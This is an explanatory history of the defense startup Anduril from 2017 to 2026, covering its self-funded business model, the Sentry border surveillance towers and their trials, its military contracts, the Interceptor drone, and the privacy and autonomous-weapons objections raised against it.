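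The objection is stronger against the kind of weapons Anduril wanted to make than against weapons in general. Aragorn carries Andúril himself and is answerable for every blow. The founders wanted machines that would do much of the watching, and eventually some of the fighting, with far fewer people involved, which is closer to what Tolkien complained about in 1945. The name was also an odd match for what they built first, a tower that watches a border day and night. Readers of Tolkien are more likely to associate such a tower with Sauron than with Aragorn's sword.

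## June 2017 to July 2020: the self-funding pitch and its first test at the border

Anduril's founders promised to develop products with investors' money and offer them to the government finished, at a set price. Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal* describes this as selling "off the shelf". Commercial parts would keep the hardware cheap, and software would do work that rivals left to expensive sensors. The company first tried this approach with a surveillance tower for the Mexican border. By July 2020, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had made the tower a regular purchase.

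### Who pays for failure

Two hypothetical companies each develop a surveillance tower (all the numbers are invented). The first has a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $1.6 million, which it collects whether development costs $20 million or $30 million. The second spends its own money on development and then sells 100 towers at $400,000 each. Each tower costs $150,000 to build, so the sales leave $25 million to cover development. If development cost $20 million, the second company makes $5 million. If it cost $30 million, the company loses $5 million, and if the government buys nothing, the company loses everything it spent.

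The self-funded company has a much stronger reason to be quick and frugal, but the government may not pay less. If the government wants 300 towers, it pays that company $120 million. Under the cost-plus contract, it would pay about $67 million for development and 300 towers, plus a fee for production. Fortune (2025) describes Anduril's founders as funding new technology themselves instead of relying on taxpayers for research and development, but that is true only until a product sells. The price then has to cover the product's development, and probably that of some products nobody bought. In return, the government avoids paying to develop a tower that doesn't work.

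Luckey has argued that the prospect of enormous rewards, not cost-plus contracts, produced the iPhone, according to The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* (2019). But Apple could sell to hundreds of millions of people, while Anduril had a handful of possible customers. The company also did not object to public money as such. In a 2018 paper for the Defense Department's AI planners, an Anduril employee cited China's multibillion-dollar support for startups and "moonshot" projects as an approach to consider.

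Prime contractors also pay for research before they have an order. Federal rules let them treat a reasonable amount of that spending as overhead and charge a share to their government contracts, so taxpayers reimburse part of it. In 2017 Anduril had no contracts to charge its research costs to, and its investors carried nearly all the risk.

### Why towers came first

The founders' 2017 pitch deck included autonomous long-range bombers, swarms of attack drones and "perimeter security on a pole", according to VRROOM's *Inside Palmer Luckey's Bid To Build A Border Wall*, a copy of Steven Levy's June 2018 Wired article. Schimpf told Levy that the new company "needed a quick win", and its $17.5 million was enough to put sensors and cameras on a pole but not to build a bomber.

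Stephens thought the Pentagon might use the pole to guard outposts in hostile territory. Luckey suggested the border. A border system would need much the same components as a battlefield one, so the company could reuse the work. Trump had also promised a border wall, Mexico was clearly not going to pay for it, and the founders expected the government to be receptive to something cheaper. They still had the battlefield in mind a year later, when Schimpf stood on a Texas bluff above the Rio Grande and told Levy that guarding a base in Afghanistan was "the same problem".

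### From radar to phone

The prototype Sentry tower was a 32-foot metal pole on a tripod, with cinder blocks to hold it down and solar panels for power. It fitted in a pickup truck, and a crew could put it up in less than an hour. It worked in four steps:

1. Radar detected movement within about two miles.
2. A camera turned toward the movement and took still pictures in quick succession.
3. Lattice, Anduril's software, judged whether the moving thing was a person, an animal, a vehicle or a tumbleweed, and gave its confidence, such as "PERSON 98%".
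4. The system sent an alert to a phone or laptop, where the user could see a box around each figure and follow it across the landscape.

Schimpf and his colleagues tested the prototype at a range in Apple Valley, California. They trained the software with open-source data and found that in certain light it could mistake the rear end of a horse for a person. Schimpf said that because the software could recognize the way a person moves, the tower did not need the expensive zoom lenses on competing systems: "If you can identify objects with AI, you don't need to see as far." But towers with a shorter range have to stand closer together.

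Seeing at night was harder, because thermal cameras cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and worked poorly in the wind and dirt of the Texas border. Luckey instead used a kind of flash photography, with a laser lighting up a distant figure as an ordinary camera photographed it. Anduril bought the lasers in bulk from the supply for a cosmetic hair-removal device. It may not have kept using this method. In July 2026 EFF, a digital-rights group, listed thermal infrared sensors among the equipment on the government's autonomous towers, though by then Anduril was not the only supplier.

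### The trials in Texas and San Diego

To test the towers on the border itself, Stephens called Will Hurd, a Republican congressman whose Texas district included more of the Mexican border than any other. Hurd liked that Anduril was not asking the government to pay for its prototypes. He introduced the founders to a rancher, who let them put up three towers.

At 7:41 a.m. on March 5, 2018, an alert reached Grimm's phone in Orange County, a thousand miles from the ranch. The app showed a dozen people crossing the property. Grimm told the rancher, who called the nearest patrol station and then followed the group on a laptop from a living room. Later that morning, agents caught 12 people who had walked out of the towers' range.

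CBP said the towers had helped agents catch 55 people in ten weeks. Agents also seized 982 pounds of marijuana, although 39 of the 55 had no involvement with drugs. The government paid for a separate trial outside San Diego, which led to 10 interceptions in its first 12 days. Reporters sometimes confused the two trials. For example, *Inside the startup that is building AI-powered military technology* (Ward and Sottile, 2019) places the 55 people near San Diego.

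The towers could evidently find people and help agents reach them. But the published results did not include how many people crossed the ranch unseen, so the 55 caught could have been most of those who crossed or a small fraction. The results also left out false alarms, which might send agents miles into the desert to find a cow. Nobody reported results from a similar stretch of border without towers, but the rancher said that people had crossed this land unpatrolled for decades, so agents would probably have caught few of the 55 otherwise. Still, ten weeks was a short test, since one group on one morning made up more than a fifth of the total.

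In July 2017, before either trial, GAO told Congress in *Southwest Border* (2017) that CBP needed to do more to assess whether its surveillance technology on land was effective.

### SBInet and the price of a mile

The government had already tried to build a virtual wall. In September 2006 Boeing won a contract for SBInet, a network of sensors on 80-foot towers that was supposed to cost $7.6 billion. By 2010 CBP had spent about $1 billion and had 15 tower systems along 53 miles of Arizona's border, according to a GAO report that Reason quotes. The secretary of homeland security canceled the rest in January 2011, after cost overruns, late deliveries and poor performance.

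SBInet cost about $19 million per mile covered. Hurd said a system like Anduril's would cost about $500,000 a mile, compared with $24.5 million for a 30-foot concrete wall. Quartz calculated that towers along the whole border would cost a little under $1 billion at Hurd's price.

Later budget figures support the estimate, though Hurd was promoting a bill for this kind of technology. In February 2020 the acting head of homeland security described a $28 million request to support 30 more towers, or about $930,000 each. If the towers stood two miles apart, as Quartz assumed, that would be roughly $470,000 a mile. Hills and gullies would raise the cost because they block a tower's view.

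The comparison with SBInet is not entirely fair, because SBInet's billion dollars included the cost of developing the system, and some sensors that cost thousands of dollars when Boeing started cost only a few dollars by 2018. The comparison with a wall is also imperfect, because a tower reports people without slowing them down as a wall does. Agents still have to catch them, and Hurd's half-million-dollar price for the system did not include the agents.

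### Selling to the Marines, the British and the Pentagon

In May 2018 Founders Fund led a $41 million Series A, the company's second formal sale of shares. Dealroom's *Anduril* estimates that the company had revenue of only $4 million that year. In 2019 Anduril raised another $120 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, four times its 2018 valuation, according to Bloomberg. The new valuation was about 250 times the estimated revenue for 2018, so investors were betting on products Anduril had yet to sell.

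A 2019 Marine Corps contract is the best early evidence that building products first could help Anduril sell them. Marine Corps Installations Command wanted towers to watch bases in Hawaii, Arizona and Japan. In March, it announced that it intended to give Anduril the contract without a competition, and invited other companies to show what they could do. Of the two that replied, one offered to install Anduril's equipment and the other sold radar that mainly tracked small drones. The command's *Justification and Approval for Use of Other Than Full and Open Competition* (2019) concluded that Anduril was the only known company with "already developed technology" that met all the requirements, and also cited CBP's experience with the towers.

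Task & Purpose's *The Marine Corps is getting ‘a web of all-seeing eyes’* put the award at $13.5 million. The trial was for one year, with an option for another. The Marines paid for the towers as a service, while CBP bought its towers outright. The Marines' arrangement was close to the founders' original plan to own the equipment and lease it, which Stephens said would encourage them to keep development costs low.

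The Marines' argument that the towers would save money was weaker than their argument that no rival had a finished product. They compared the towers with a physical barrier full of sensors, at $10,000 to $60,000 a foot. Even the low end comes to about $53 million a mile, more than twice the price Hurd gave for a concrete wall.

In Britain, the Royal Navy announced a partnership between Anduril and the Royal Marines. Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal that the Navy's chief technology officer called the company's systems "game changing", but did not give a contract value.

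Anduril had also begun work in 2018 on Project Maven, the Pentagon drone-video program that Google employees had protested. The Intercept, citing documents, reported that Anduril was using Lattice to build a virtual view of the front line that could show soldiers potential targets. The first phase was complete by March 2019, and initial plans were to use the system in Afghanistan.

Google had responded to the protests by deciding not to renew its Maven contract. In August 2018 Luckey and Stephens criticized that decision in the Washington Post, writing that companies that wanted peace "should stand with, not against, the United States' defense community". Luckey, in *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, added that getting serious about national security would often mean "picking sides". The column did not mention that Anduril was starting work on Maven, according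 to The Intercept. Luckey and Stephens should have disclosed this, since they were criticizing Google for leaving the project.

### A regular place in the budget

CBP tested four towers in the San Diego area in early 2018 and had bought 56 more by the summer of 2020. On July 2, 2020, it declared the towers a program of record, with plans to buy another 140 over the next two fiscal years, Nextgov's *CBP taps Anduril for virtual border sentinel system* (2020) reported. The change moved the towers from research and development to their own budget line, according to Defense Daily.

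The day before, Anduril had announced raising $200 million at a valuation of about $1.9 billion. Shen (2020), in *Controversial surveillance startup Anduril gets a $1.9 billion valuation*, names Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor. Investors had now put in nearly $380 million, several times what the government had publicly committed, so Anduril had paid for its early growth mostly with private money.

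### The objections

Autonomous towers monitor everyone within range, including Americans who live near the border. Luckey told Ward and Sottile that Anduril's border system did not use facial recognition or store anyone's identity. But he admitted that a customer could run the images through its own facial recognition software, and said, "There's nothing you could do to stop people from combining things."

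Chavez (2019), writing for the Latino advocacy group Mijente in *Anduril’s New Border Surveillance Contract With the US Marine Corps & CBP*, objected that the company was training algorithms to carry out racist policies. In 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union asked Congress not to fund a "smart wall" because the Department of Homeland Security had a poor record of protecting privacy and making technology work, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP designates autonomous surveillance towers along southern border a "program of record"*.

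Luckey's general reply was that voters should elect people who will use the technology well, and that a company should not withhold it from the armed forces because somebody might misuse it. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize the protests at Google, thought voters had too little information to do this. She said companies treat the details as trade secrets and the military classifies them. In 2019, Anduril would not release a full list of its contracts, which supports her point.

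Critics of border surveillance also blame it for deaths. People who know a route has towers may go around them through hotter, rougher country, where they are more likely to die of heat or thirst. The towers could also save lives by alerting agents to people who are lost. The net effect depends on where people go to avoid the towers, but the 2018 trials reported only the people agents caught.

### "A line we're drawing"

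Schimpf and Stephens were coy in 2018 when Levy asked whether Anduril would ever build systems that kill people, though the company had pitched bombers and attack drones a year earlier. Schimpf said that it was focused on intelligence and surveillance "right now". He added, about weapons, "I wouldn't say that's a line we're drawing." Stephens said the answer sounded shifty only because nobody knew what a weapon would be in twenty years.

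In October 2019 Anduril unveiled the Interceptor, a drone about as heavy as a bowling ball that destroys other drones by ramming them at around 100 miles per hour. It finds and follows the target by itself, but a person gives the final order to attack, according to The War Zone's *The U.S. Military Is Buying These Small Interceptor Drones*. Anduril had already shipped dozens to American and British forces. Luckey said the company was working on larger versions that might stop a helicopter or a cruise missile.

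A helicopter usually has people in it, so the larger versions would bring the company much closer to Levy's question. Fortune (2019) reported that Marta Kosmyna, who campaigned against autonomous weapons, said Anduril had already "opened the so-called Pandora's box". Grimm told BusinessDay that he could not imagine "a scenario when humans are taken out of the loop". Requiring a human order was a choice about how to use the Interceptor, and Anduril or a customer could later change it.

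### Self-funding in 2025 and 2026

Anduril still raises a great deal of private money. In June 2025 it raised $2.5 billion, including $1 billion from Founders Fund, according to Mathews (2025), in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*. In March 2026 the Army announced a contract with the company worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years, though actual orders may come to much less. Mathews (2026) sees the contract as part of a shift toward large fixed-price deals with startups, but notes that established contractors have long had such deals.

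Governments have also helped pay for some of the technology that Anduril now sells. In 2021 the company bought Area-I, a drone maker that had developed its products largely under government contracts. A year later the Australian government agreed to share the cost of developing Ghost Shark, Anduril's large robotic submarine.

Anduril now has a competitor at the border that has also spent its own money. GDIT, part of the established prime contractor General Dynamics, supplied 200 of the existing towers in Texas and unveiled a new autonomous tower with longer-range cameras and more computing power in March 2026, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). It hoped to win some of the work in a government plan to upgrade 148 towers and add 50 that year.
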